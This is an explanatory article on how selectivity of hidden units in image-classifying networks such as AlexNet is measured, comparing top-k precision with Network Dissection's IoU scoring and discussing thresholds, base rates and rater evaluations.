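# Top-k precision and Network Dissection as measures of selectivity in hidden units

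## Hidden units and how a detector is scored

A neural network that classifies photographs processes them through layers of small components, each of which outputs a number. To learn what the network has learned, researchers often examine these components one at a time. If most of the photographs that produce a component's highest outputs contain a lamp, they call it a "lamp detector". Two procedures made this practice quantitative. Top-k precision, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the share of the k photographs with the highest outputs for a component that show one concept. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, compares the parts of a photograph where a component is most active with the parts that human annotators have marked as lamp, bus and so on. Both procedures look only at a component's strongest responses, which are a small fraction of all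 its responses, and critics have since argued that many of the resulting labels are misleading.

### Units, activations and the pictures behind them

Much of the evidence comes from AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection in which each picture has a single class label, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". The other relevant collection is Places, which contains scenes such as kitchens, bedrooms and forests. Its later version, Places-365, has more than two million pictures. A bedroom photograph in Places is labelled "bedroom", but the lamp on the nightstand has no label, so checking a lamp detector on Places requires a second set of labels, from human raters or from annotators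 who outline objects.

A *unit* is a component of the network that outputs a single number, called its *activation*, for a given input. In a fully connected layer, a unit computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer below, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that many of AlexNet's units have an activation of exactly zero for a large proportion of photographs.

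In a convolutional layer, a unit is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the picture and produces one number at each position. Together these numbers form the unit's *activation map*. *Lecture 9* of a Stanford course (Li, Johnson and Yeung, 2018) lists 256 filters in conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, each with a 13 by 13 map. One photograph therefore produces 43,264 numbers in conv5. Researchers conventionally count these as 256 units, because all 169 positions in a map share the same weights and so respond to the same pattern in different places. To rank photographs by a convolutional unit's activation, a researcher has to reduce the map to one number, usually its highest value.

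Conv5 is followed by two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 units each, and then by the output layer, fc8, with 1,000 units. Training assigns each fc8 unit to a class, so one unit's activation has to rise for goldfinches and another's for school buses. The 8,448 units in conv5, fc6 and fc7 are *hidden* units, which training does not assign to any concept, so researchers have to work out any labels for them afterwards.

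### Why anyone labels a single unit

A label is meant to be a short description of a unit's behaviour. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), it should approximate, in terms a person can follow, the function that maps an input to the unit's activation. A good label describes both which inputs produce a high activation and which do not, so the images that activate a unit most strongly are at best half of the evidence.

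The practice resembles an older one in neuroscience, in which researchers record from one brain cell at a time while showing the subject pictures. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, Jerome Lettvin coined "grandmother cell" as a joke in a 1969 lecture, for an imagined cell that stands for one's grandmother and nothing else. The most famous candidate is a neuron that Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded in an epilepsy patient and described in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. It fired for all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and barely or not at all for the other 80. The team did not claim that the cell coded only for Aniston, and warned that they could explore just "a tiny portion of stimulus space" in the time they had. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*,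 the neuron did also respond to Aniston's co-star Lisa Kudrow.

People who study artificial networks borrowed both methods and vocabulary from neuroscience. For example, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, modelled their index of class selectivity on those used in systems neuroscience. Neuroscientists have limited recording time, but a network researcher can record the response of every unit in AlexNet to every photograph in ImageNet, however uninteresting the response.

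Artificial grandmother cells, technically called *localist* units, exist at least in small networks. A localist unit activates more strongly for every member of a class than for anything outside it. In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) reported such units for letters and for whole words in a recurrent network, whose hidden layer feeds back into itself and so can hold several items at once. They explained that when several words are active together, codes spread over many shared units blend into a pattern that can't be separated, and a unit reserved for one letter avoids this problem.

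In a follow-up experiment, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) built a network with 200 hidden units and a toy language of 1,000 possible three-part words, then recorded every unit's response to every word. Unit 18 had an activation near 1 for all words containing K and near 0 for all the others. They scored each unit by the smallest gap between its activation for any word with a given letter and for any word without it. A positive gap means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Units like Unit 18 appeared when the network had to recall lists of words from a large vocabulary, but never when it saw words one at a time.

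Even a near-perfect detector may have little effect on its network's performance. Two of the 200 units, 152 and 155, responded selectively to the letter I. Unit 155 was the better detector, scoring .99 out of 1 against .42 for unit 152. Yet when the team deleted unit 155, the network recalled words with an I as before, whereas deleting unit 152 made it fail on all of them. The scores below describe what activates a unit, and finding out how the network uses that unit takes a different kind of experiment.

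Localist selectivity is a very strict standard, because a unit can fail it on a single picture. Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, looked at AlexNet's output unit for "goldfinch" after the final step that turns scores into probabilities. For 95.2% of the goldfinch photographs, the activation was higher than for any photograph of anything else. The unit still fails the localist test, because a few goldfinch photographs activated it less than a few other pictures did. It is clearly a goldfinch detector all the same, so it makes sense to measure how far a unit falls short of perfect selectivity, and in which direction.

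### One table, six numbers

A hidden unit becomes a yes/no detector for a concept once researchers choose an activation threshold. Every image above the threshold counts as "on" and every other image as "off", and researchers can check these outputs against the labels. Some set the threshold to include a fixed number of images, such as the 60 with the strongest activations, and others a fixed fraction.

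Suppose there are 100,000 photographs, of which 100 show a lamp, and an invented unit sorts them like this:

| | Unit on | Unit off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp in the picture | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No lamp | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole dataset that shows the concept, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. This is realistic because ImageNet has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so each makes up about 0.1% of the pictures.

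The rows give two quantities. *Recall*, or the hit rate, is the share of lamp pictures that turn the unit on, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of lampless pictures that turn it on, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. *Informedness* is recall minus the false-positive rate, .90 − .01 = .89. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit whose activity is unrelated to lamps. Because informedness depends on the threshold, Gale and colleagues compute it for each unit at every threshold and for every class, then keep the highest value, the *maximum informedness*.

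The other two come from the "on" column. *Precision* is the share of images above the threshold that show the concept, which is 90 of 1,089, or 8.3%. The *false-discovery share* is the share of those images that do not show it, or 91.7%.

So this unit catches nine lamps in ten and wrongly responds to only one lampless picture in a hundred, and yet more than nine out of ten of the pictures that turn it on have no lamp in them. There is no contradiction. One per cent of a very large group is still a lot of pictures, and it swamps 90% of a tiny one. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

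$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

and the base rate does most of the work. Here is the same unit, with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, on four imaginary datasets of 100,000 pictures:

| Base rate | Lamp pictures that turn it on | Other pictures that turn it on | Precision | False-discovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
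| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 91.7% |

Informedness is .89 in every row. It compares a share of the lamp pictures with a share of the pictures without lamps, so the relative size of the two groups does not affect it.

Recall is the right measure for predicting whether the unit will respond to a lamp, and precision for judging whether a lamp is present when the unit responds. Calling the unit a "lamp detector" suggests that both are high. Accuracy, the share of all pictures that the unit gets right, is not useful for a concept this rare, because a unit that never turns on would get about 99.9% of these pictures right.

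Precision also depends heavily on the threshold. If we raise the invented unit's threshold until only 20 pictures remain, 18 of them showing lamps, precision rises from 8.3% to 90% even though the unit itself has not changed. Recall falls from 90% to 18%, because 82 of the 100 lamp pictures now count as "off", and informedness falls from .89 to .18. A researcher who looks at the 20 pictures that activate the unit most will see an excellent lamp detector, while one who uses the lower threshold will see a unit that responds mostly to other things, though far more readily to lamps than to anything else.

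Zhou and colleagues used 75% precision as the cut-off for calling a unit a detector. To reach it while keeping its 90 hits, the invented unit could have at most 30 false positives among the 99,900 negative pictures. That is a false-positive rate of 0.03%, which is very demanding for a single hidden unit.

### The same quantities under other names

The literature is careless with these words, and in one case two groups use the same pair of terms in opposite senses.

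Most papers on image units use "precision", as above, to mean the share of top images that show the concept. They treat the concept label as the truth and the unit as a classifier that predicts it. Oikarinen and colleagues reverse these roles, so a label saying that a picture shows a lamp counts as a prediction that the unit will be on, and the unit's activation is the truth. This swaps false positives and false negatives. In the table above, the 999 lampless pictures that turned the unit on become false negatives, and the 10 lamps that left it off become false positives. The 8.3% is now "recall" and the 90% is now "precision".

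Their choice is reasonable because they want to know how well a label predicts a unit. They also say that it is arbitrary and that Zhou and colleagues made the other one. But the difference can badly mislead a reader who moves between papers. When Oikarinen and colleagues criticise evaluations that measure only "recall", they mean the quantity that Zhou and colleagues reported as precision. From here on, precision always means the share of images above the threshold that show the concept, and recall means the share of images showing the concept that are above the threshold, whichever term the original paper used.

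"False alarm rate" also needs care. Gale and colleagues define it as the false-positive rate, but report a value above 99% for an AlexNet unit that responds to monarch butterflies and has an informedness of .91. That value is impossible under their definition, because recall never exceeds 1 and an informedness of .91 therefore allows a false-positive rate of at most .09. They explain the figure by saying that over 99% of the images above the threshold are not monarchs, so they mean the false-discovery share.

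Even on that reading, the number is slightly too high. The dataset had 721,536 photographs, of which 1,241 showed monarchs. Nine per cent of the rest is about 64,800. If every monarch photograph was also above the threshold, roughly 98% of the photographs above it were false discoveries, so even with the correction the unit is still a poor butterfly detector at that threshold.

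## How top-k precision labels a unit

Top-k precision comes from a study of whether a network trained only to name scenes also learns to recognise the objects in them. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014, often cited as 2015 because it appeared at a conference that year), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million Places photographs in 205 scene categories. They already had signs that the scene network relied on objects. When they deleted parts of a bedroom picture for as long as the network still classified it as a bedroom, the bed remained in 87% of cases.

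### From 200,000 photographs to a label

The team ran about 200,000 photographs through both networks. Roughly half showed objects from ImageNet's test set, and half showed scenes from the SUN database. For each unit, they ranked the photographs by activation.

A ranking shows which pictures activate a unit, but not what in the picture is responsible. A bedroom photograph may contain a bed, a lamp, curtains and a wall. So the team made about 5,000 copies of each top-ranked photograph, each with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels covered up in a different place, and ran all the copies through the network. If covering the lampshade changes the activation sharply and covering the pillow does not, the unit depends on the lampshade. This gave a map of the important patches in each photograph. The team centred the maps on the point where the unit was most active and averaged them, to estimate how large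 a region the unit depends on in practice. In the scene network's pool5 layer, the region was about 72 pixels across on average, although the network's wiring would allow 195. (Pool5 is conv5 after a step that keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood of the activation map, so it has the same 256 units.)

The team then segmented the photographs to show only the regions that activate the unit, and gave the top 60 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers had to name the theme the images shared, mark the images that did not fit it, and assign the theme to one of six levels. From low to high, these were simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, and scenes. Workers could write any label they liked, because the team thought a fixed list might hide interesting themes. As a quality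 check, the team included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could not submit the task until they had marked all three as misfits.

A unit's precision was the share of its images that the worker did not mark as misfits. When the team counted the units at each level, they included only those with precision above 75%.

In slides about the paper, Zhou and colleagues gave the scores of five pool5 units:

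| Unit | Workers' label | Level | Precision | Above 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | legs | object part | 96% | yes |
| 76 | ocean | scene | 93% | yes |
| 13 | lamps | object | 84% | yes |
| 112 | pool table | object | 70% | no |
| 22 | dinner table | scene | 60% | no |

For unit 13, a score of 84% means that about 50 of the 60 images showed a lamp. No count out of 60 gives exactly this score, since 50 images would give 83% and 51 would give 85%. But all five scores in the table are possible counts out of 57, including 84%, which would be 48 images. Perhaps the 60 images included the three planted ones, leaving 57 to score. The scores could also be averages of several workers' counts. The images scored for the unit make up about 0.03% of the 200,000 photographs.

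### What the workers found

About 60% of the units in each layer passed the cut-off. In both networks, labels for colours and simple elements were more common in the early layers, and labels for objects and scenes in the later ones. Surprisingly, the scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network was trained on object labels.

The slides list 151 of 256 pool5 units as object units for the scene network and 59 of 256 for the ImageNet network. The paper says that 115 of the scene network's pool5 units did not detect objects, which leaves 141. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up study that asked new raters to confirm the labels, lists 114. The scene network has many more object units than the ImageNet network by any of these counts, but the number of "object detectors"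 in a layer evidently depends a good deal on how one checks them.

Several units often shared a label. In the scene network's pool5, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit preferred a particular kind of lamp. The team suggested that the 115 units without an object label might reflect incomplete training or a second way of representing scenes, through textures and parts.

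Some evidence suggests that the labels capture something real. Using SUN's object annotations, the team measured how often each object was the most informative for telling scenes apart. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with this measure, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was. If workers had just been naming whatever turns up most in photographs, we would expect the second correlation to be the higher of the two. The team also tested how well units outline objects in SUN, a harder test than precision because missed objects count against the unit.

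### A label fitted to its own evidence

The same worker wrote each label to describe a set of images and then scored it on those images. This is like testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it, so the score will tend to be too high. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data for writing a label and for evaluating it. With 60 images, one worker could write a label from the odd-ranked images and another could score it on the even-ranked ones.

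Three workers originally described each unit and rated their own confidence. The unit's label was the most common description where the workers agreed, and the most confident one where they did not. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, then showed new raters 15 of each unit's strongest images and asked whether the label fitted most of them. The raters accepted the labels of 194 of the 256 conv5 units, and a second group found 91% of those labels descriptive. So most of the labels make sense to people other than the worker who wrote them. But the raters still saw only the strongest images, and a label had to fit only most of them, which is an easier standard than 75%.

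A more basic problem is that precision does not penalise a label for being too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is on for the dogs and the cat. The right label, "pet", has a precision of 100%, but "animal" does too, because every picture that turns the unit on shows an animal. "Dog" gets only 67%. A worker who wants few misfits therefore does better with a broad label. The planted images limit this somewhat, since a label such as "indoor things" fails if one of them shows a kitchen. But they do little to separate "lamp" from "table lamp" if none shows a lamp.

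The workers labeled unit 13 "lamps", whereas Bau and colleagues describe it as a detector of table lamps. If they are right, the workers' label wrongly implies that the unit also responds to chandeliers and street lamps. The label would still score 84%, because precision depends only on the top-k pictures. Finding such an error requires pictures of lamps that do not activate the unit.

The same images can also support different labels. For one conv4 unit in the scene network, the human label was "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection's automatic label was "crosswalk". A crosswalk is mostly parallel lines, so both labels can fit the images that activate the unit most. The labels differ in whether they imply that the unit would also respond to window blinds, or to a crosswalk seen from the side.

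Zhou and colleagues' three tasks also assumed that a theme exists. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, let annotators answer "no" or "not sure". They studied the 256 conv5 filters of an AlexNet that they had adapted to locate objects. For each filter and each of 16 object classes, such as cars, an expert saw the ten images of that class with the strongest activations and judged whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven of them. On average, 7% of filters responded consistently to a part of the object, 3% to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour. Most filters had no identifiable theme. The combined 20% isn't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 60%, because a filter that responds only to birds won't show a theme when tested on pictures of cars. Still, it suggests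 that people often reject a theme when they are allowed to.

Even a real theme does not prove that the unit is special. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes an experiment that ranked images by a random weighted combination of units instead of by a single unit. The top images for these random mixtures seemed to share a theme just as often, both in a small network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. This evidence came from looking at rows of pictures, and Bau and colleagues later disputed the conclusion using whole-dataset scores. But their follow-up paper includes a random mixture of conv5 units whose strongest patches look like a very consistent set of heads. The match with heads was weaker over the whole dataset, which the top patches alone would not show.

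### How much a 75% cut-off can distinguish

The cut-off of three quarters is 45 of the 60 images, so one or two images can decide whether a unit counts as a detector. If the 60 images were a random sample from a large pool and 45 of them fit the label, the 95% confidence interval for the share of fitting images in the pool would be roughly 0.63 to 0.84. The interval would be 0.72 to 0.91 for the lamp unit, with about 50 fitting images, and 0.57 to 0.80 for the pool table unit, with 42. These two intervals overlap and both include the cut-off, although only the lamp unit passes.

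These intervals are too generous because they assume a random sample, whereas a top-60 list contains the 60 pictures that activate the unit most. Nothing guarantees that 84% of the next 60 will also show lamps, let alone 84% of all the pictures that activate the unit. Collecting more photographs doesn't narrow the interval in the usual way either, because new pictures with stronger activations replace old ones on the list, which can itself change the score.

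Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' study gives an idea of how much the choice of images matters. Experts who saw ten images at a time judged that 59 of the 105 object parts outlined in the dataset had a filter that responded to them. When the team tested filters, alone and in combination, on every instance of each part and counted false alarms, only 34 parts had a detector. The second test also required detectors to locate the part accurately, which explains part of the drop.

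The workers' own mistakes add to the uncertainty. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether images showed clear-cut concepts, such as a lizard, and found that about 13% of the answers were wrong. If a worker makes errors at this rate in both directions, a unit needs a true precision of about 84% to score 75%, because

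$$0.84 \times 0.87 + 0.16 \times 0.13 \approx 0.75$$

A unit whose images all fit would score only 87% on average. The legs unit scored 96%, so Zhou and colleagues' workers were probably more accurate than this, at least on easy themes. On harder themes, misjudging five or six of the 60 images could lower a unit's score from 84% to below the cut-off.

### Class names instead of descriptions

Paying people to look at 60 images per unit is slow, so researchers have also used an automatic version. They take the images that activate a unit most strongly, find the most common dataset class among them, and use that class's share of the images as the unit's precision. Gale and colleagues used the top 100 images in their 2019 paper and the top 60 in most of their 2020 paper. They described this method as an approximation of the original procedure.

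The scores are far lower than with human labels. Over the top 100 images, the mean precision of AlexNet's hidden units was 9.6% in conv5, 12.1% in fc6 and 15.4% in fc7. The best conv5 unit that Gale and colleagues tested scored 77%, barely above the cut-off that about 60% of units had passed with human labels. A few units in the fully connected layers did much better, including the monarch butterfly units. The labels may not be the only reason for the lower scores, because Gale and colleagues also used a larger set of photographs, all of which AlexNet had classified correctly.

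But the score depends heavily on the labels, because ImageNet's classes are often very narrow and a unit can respond to something broader. In another experiment, Gale and colleagues showed volunteers synthetic pictures designed to activate a unit as strongly as possible. For conv5 unit 183, the volunteers said "dogs", while the photograph that activated the unit most belonged to the class "flat-coated retriever". Suppose a unit's top 60 images are all dogs, with three from each of 20 breeds. Its precision is 100% if a worker labels it "dogs", but only 5% in the automatic version. Merging related classes helps, as when Gale and colleagues combined school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses to test supposed bus detectors, but someone has to decide which classes to merge.

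A class name also applies to the whole photograph, whereas Zhou and colleagues' workers judged the region that activates the unit. A wheel detector's top images might be spread over sports cars, tractors and bicycles, so it would score poorly on every class. With the scene labels of Places, a perfect lamp detector could at best be called a "bedroom" unit, and every kitchen or office with a lamp would lower its score. Class labels can also produce a misleadingly high score, since a unit that responds to water might pass for a detector of some kind of fish.

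In return, the automatic version is cheap and repeatable. Its label is still chosen after the fact as the best of 1,000, but we can calculate how much that choice raises precision by chance. In 100 photographs drawn at random from 1,000 equally common classes, the most common class will usually appear twice, for a precision of 2%. The conv5 mean of 9.6% is nearly five times as high, so even these units, despite their low precision, are on average more selective than chance. We can't calculate such a baseline for free descriptions, because nobody can list all the labels that a worker might have written.

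The way of summarising the class names matters too. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, also took the top 100 images, but in their main analysis they counted how many classes appear among them. With $N$ images from $M$ classes, their index is

$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

The index is 1 if all the images belong to one class and 0 if no two do. Over half the units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-M, a network similar to AlexNet, scored above 0.6. The index can differ widely from precision, so these scores don't necessarily mean that the units were more selective than those Gale and colleagues measured. A unit with 20 classes among its top 100 images has an index of 0.81, but its precision could be anywhere from 5% to 81%, depending on how many of those images belong to its most common class.

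Other researchers have gone back to free descriptions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports 60,000 of them, covering 20,000 units in seven networks. Three people described each unit after seeing the regions that activated it in its top 15 images. The researchers then trained a model on these descriptions to write new ones. One unit in the paper responds to grass when there are animals nearby, but not to grass alone. No ImageNet or Places class matches that pattern, so the automatic version of top-k precision would miss it. But the descriptions still come from each unit's strongest responses, using 15 images instead of 60.

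## How Network Dissection labels a unit

In Network Dissection, annotators outline many concepts in a large set of photographs once, and a program then measures how well each unit's activation map matches the outlines. No one has to look at the pictures that activate each unit most strongly, which made it practical to label every unit in networks much larger than AlexNet, such as ResNet-152, whose last convolutional layer alone has 2,048 units.

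### A dictionary of outlined concepts

The photographs come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has six categories of concept:

| Category | Concepts | Pictures per concept (average) | Area with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole picture |
| Object | 584 | 491 | outlined pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | outlined pixels |
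| Material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole picture |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | every pixel, by program |

One pixel can have several labels. A pixel on the front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The team merged synonyms and left out concepts with fewer than ten pictures. They report 1,197 concepts in total, although the category counts add up to 1,376, possibly because some words appear in more than one category.

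Network Dissection can only give a unit a label that is in Broden. In the follow-up study, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for. They add that a unit that responds to something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may match "chair" too poorly to count as a chair detector.

### From activation map to label

The program first runs every picture in Broden through the network and records the unit's activation at each position of its map. Broden must contain at least 59,250 pictures, since a colour appears in that many on average. A conv5 unit in AlexNet has 169 positions per picture, so it produces at least ten million activations. Each unit has its own activation threshold, the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. Roughly 50,000 of the conv5 unit's positions are above its threshold.

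The program then uses bilinear interpolation to enlarge each 13 by 13 map to the size of the picture, filling the gaps between neighbouring positions with smoothly changing values. The pixels above the threshold form the unit's *mask*, which shows where in the picture the unit is on.

Next, the program compares the mask with every concept by computing their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area that either covers:

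$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ on picture $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled as concept $c$. The program sums the areas over the dataset before dividing, so the result is one score for the whole dataset, not an average over pictures. For each concept, it uses only pictures with at least one label from that concept's category. Without this rule, a close-up of woven cloth with no labelled objects would count against every object detector that activated on it.

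Network Dissection labels a unit with the concept that has the highest IoU among those above the detector cut-off of 0.04. If no concept exceeds the cut-off, the unit has no label.

Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by its number of *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts among its labels. This can be much smaller than the number of labelled units, because several units can share a label. In MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a listing for an early stage of training, ten units are labelled "grass" and nine "sky". MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, which lists the units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places, has only 11 more labelled units but more than twice as many concepts. Repetition is even more common in large networks. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba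 counted 774 object detectors in a ResNet trained on Places, for just 84 different objects.

### Counting what the unit misses

Top-k precision always uses k pictures, whereas Network Dissection uses a fixed fraction of positions, so it uses more positions in a larger dataset. The 50,000 positions selected for a conv5 unit could fill about 300 whole pictures or be scattered over tens of thousands, but either is far more than 60. But Network Dissection treats the other 99.5% of positions as "off", whether the activation there is zero or just below the threshold.

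A more important difference is that IoU falls when a unit misses part of a concept. If $p$ is the share of the mask that lies on the concept (precision, in pixels) and $r$ is the share of the concept that the mask covers (recall), then

$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

so IoU can never be higher than either of them. We can apply this to the invented lamp unit from the first section by counting pictures instead of pixels. With the high threshold that leaves only 20 pictures, its precision is 90%, but its IoU is only 0.18 because it misses 82 of the 100 lamps. With the lower threshold, it finds 90 lamps, but its IoU is 0.08 because of all the false positives.

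IoU also penalises labels that are too broad. In the six-animal example, a unit that was on for two dogs and a cat had 100% precision for both "pet" and "animal". Its IoU is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal", because the bear, the monkey and the flamingo count as misses.

### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Suppose a mask covers a share $m$ of all pixels, a concept covers a share $c$, and they overlap on a share $o$. Then

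$$\text{IoU} = \frac{o}{m + c - o}$$

and setting this to 0.04 gives $o = (m + c)/26$. The overlap has to be at least one twenty-sixth of the two areas added together.

If the mask and the concept each cover 0.5% of pixels, a unit can get the concept's label when only about 7.7% of its mask lies on the concept, an overlap of 0.038% of pixels. If the concept covers 5% of pixels and the mask still covers 0.5%, about 42% of the mask has to lie on the concept, but that overlap is only 4.2% of the concept.

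There is also a ceiling. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. So even a perfectly placed mask can't have an IoU above the smaller area divided by the larger:

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m, c)}{\max(m, c)}$$

When a unit's mask covers 0.5% of pixels, a concept can't pass the 0.04 threshold if it covers more than 12.5% of pixels (0.5/12.5 = 0.04) or less than 0.02% (0.02/0.5 = 0.04).

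| Concept's share of pixels | Share of mask on the concept at IoU 0.04 | Share of concept found at IoU 0.04 | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 23% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 42% | 4.2% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% | 0.04 |

The same cut-off is thus easier to meet for rare concepts than for common ones. A mask covering a random 0.5% of the image area would have an expected IoU below 0.005 for any concept, so a unit that passes scores at least eight times higher than chance.

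Eleven colours share all the pixels in Broden, so the average colour covers 9.1% of them, which puts the ceiling on its score at 0.055. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can be its detector, even one that responds only to that colour.

For other categories, using only pictures with labels of the same category changes the numbers. The average texture covers less than 0.24% of all Broden pixels, but about 2.1% of the pixels in the texture pictures, because there are 47 textures. A scene with only ten pictures would cover less than 0.02% of Broden, too little to pass. Among the roughly 17,800 scene pictures, it covers about 0.06% and can pass. The mask's share also changes, because it is fixed at 0.5% only over the whole dataset. If the mask of a unit that responds strongly to textures covers 3% of the pixels in the texture pictures, a texture that covers between 0.12%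 and 75% of those pixels can pass.

The choice of 0.5% therefore affects which labels are possible. Zhou and colleagues varied this fraction from 0.25% to 4% and found fewer objects with smaller fractions, and more colours, textures and large regions with larger ones. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was "brown". Zhou and colleagues conclude that a tight threshold reveals what is specific about a unit. This is reasonable, but part of the effect comes from how the score is calculated. A colour that covers 10% of pixels can score at most 0.05 with a 0.5% mask and 0.40 with a 4% mask, so "brown" was unlikely to be the best label at the tight threshold, whatever the units responded to.

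### What raters thought of the labels

Bau and colleagues tested the automatic labels the same way as the human ones, with 15 top patches per unit. They mixed the two kinds of label, and the raters didn't know which was which. They tested only units for which earlier raters had accepted the human label. In conv5, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91% of the human ones.

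The gap was larger in earlier layers. In conv1, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. The team attributes this to Broden's limited choice of colours and textures. Within conv5, the result depended on the type of unit. Network Dissection did slightly better than people on scenes (86% against 81%), worse on objects (75% against 90%) and much worse on textures (39% against 96%). Some disagreements seem to come from choosing the wrong category. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "windows" and the program assigned the texture "chequered".

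But like top-k precision, this test uses only the strongest responses, so it can't reveal whether a "lamp" unit misses most lamps or whether the rest of its mask lies on other things. IoU was supposed to catch these errors. The random mixture of units whose strongest patches looked like a consistent set of heads would probably have passed this test too.

### Rotating the layer

A different experiment tests the suggestion in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that random mixtures of units are as meaningful as the units themselves. If they are, a label for unit 13 is little evidence of how the network organises what it has learned, because any other mixture would also have some label.

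Bau and colleagues treated the activations of the 256 conv5 units at each position as a point in 256-dimensional space and applied a random rotation. Each new "unit" is then a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could reverse it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on rotated activations, the network's accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

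The number of unique detectors nevertheless fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it gradually, and it fell for both Places and ImageNet networks in ten repetitions. This is good evidence against the idea that all mixtures are equally meaningful, and unlike the raters' test, it uses the whole dataset. The rotated units also provide a baseline for the 0.04 cut-off, because they would have passed too if it were so low that almost anything passed.

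MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* shows results for a rotated conv4 layer. At least 11 of the 49 detectors are labeled "grid", with scores up to 0.17. So a score well above the 0.04 cut-off doesn't guarantee that a unit is special, at least when the label is a texture.

The result also depends on the network's design. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the experiment with the same two thresholds on three networks trained on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost detectors when rotated. A ResNet-50 without the step that sets negative values to zero at the end of each block did not, and ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this step, gained detectors. Before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer detectors than the ordinary ResNet-50.

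Their explanation is that this step, known as ReLU, acts on each unit separately. Reordering the units or multiplying each by a positive number gives the same result before or after ReLU, but rotating them does not. ReLU gives single units a special role, whereas without it any set of mixtures of units would serve equally well. The 80% drop is therefore a reason to study single units in AlexNet and similar networks, but not in every network.

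### Is 0.04 too low?

Bau and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.04 as the cut-off. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls it "surprisingly low" and notes that even the best units on display reach an IoU of only about 0.30. Bau and colleagues partly address the choice by reporting that other cut-offs change the number of detectors in every network but not the ranking of the networks. They give no counts for any other cut-off, so it is hard to judge how stable the ranking is.

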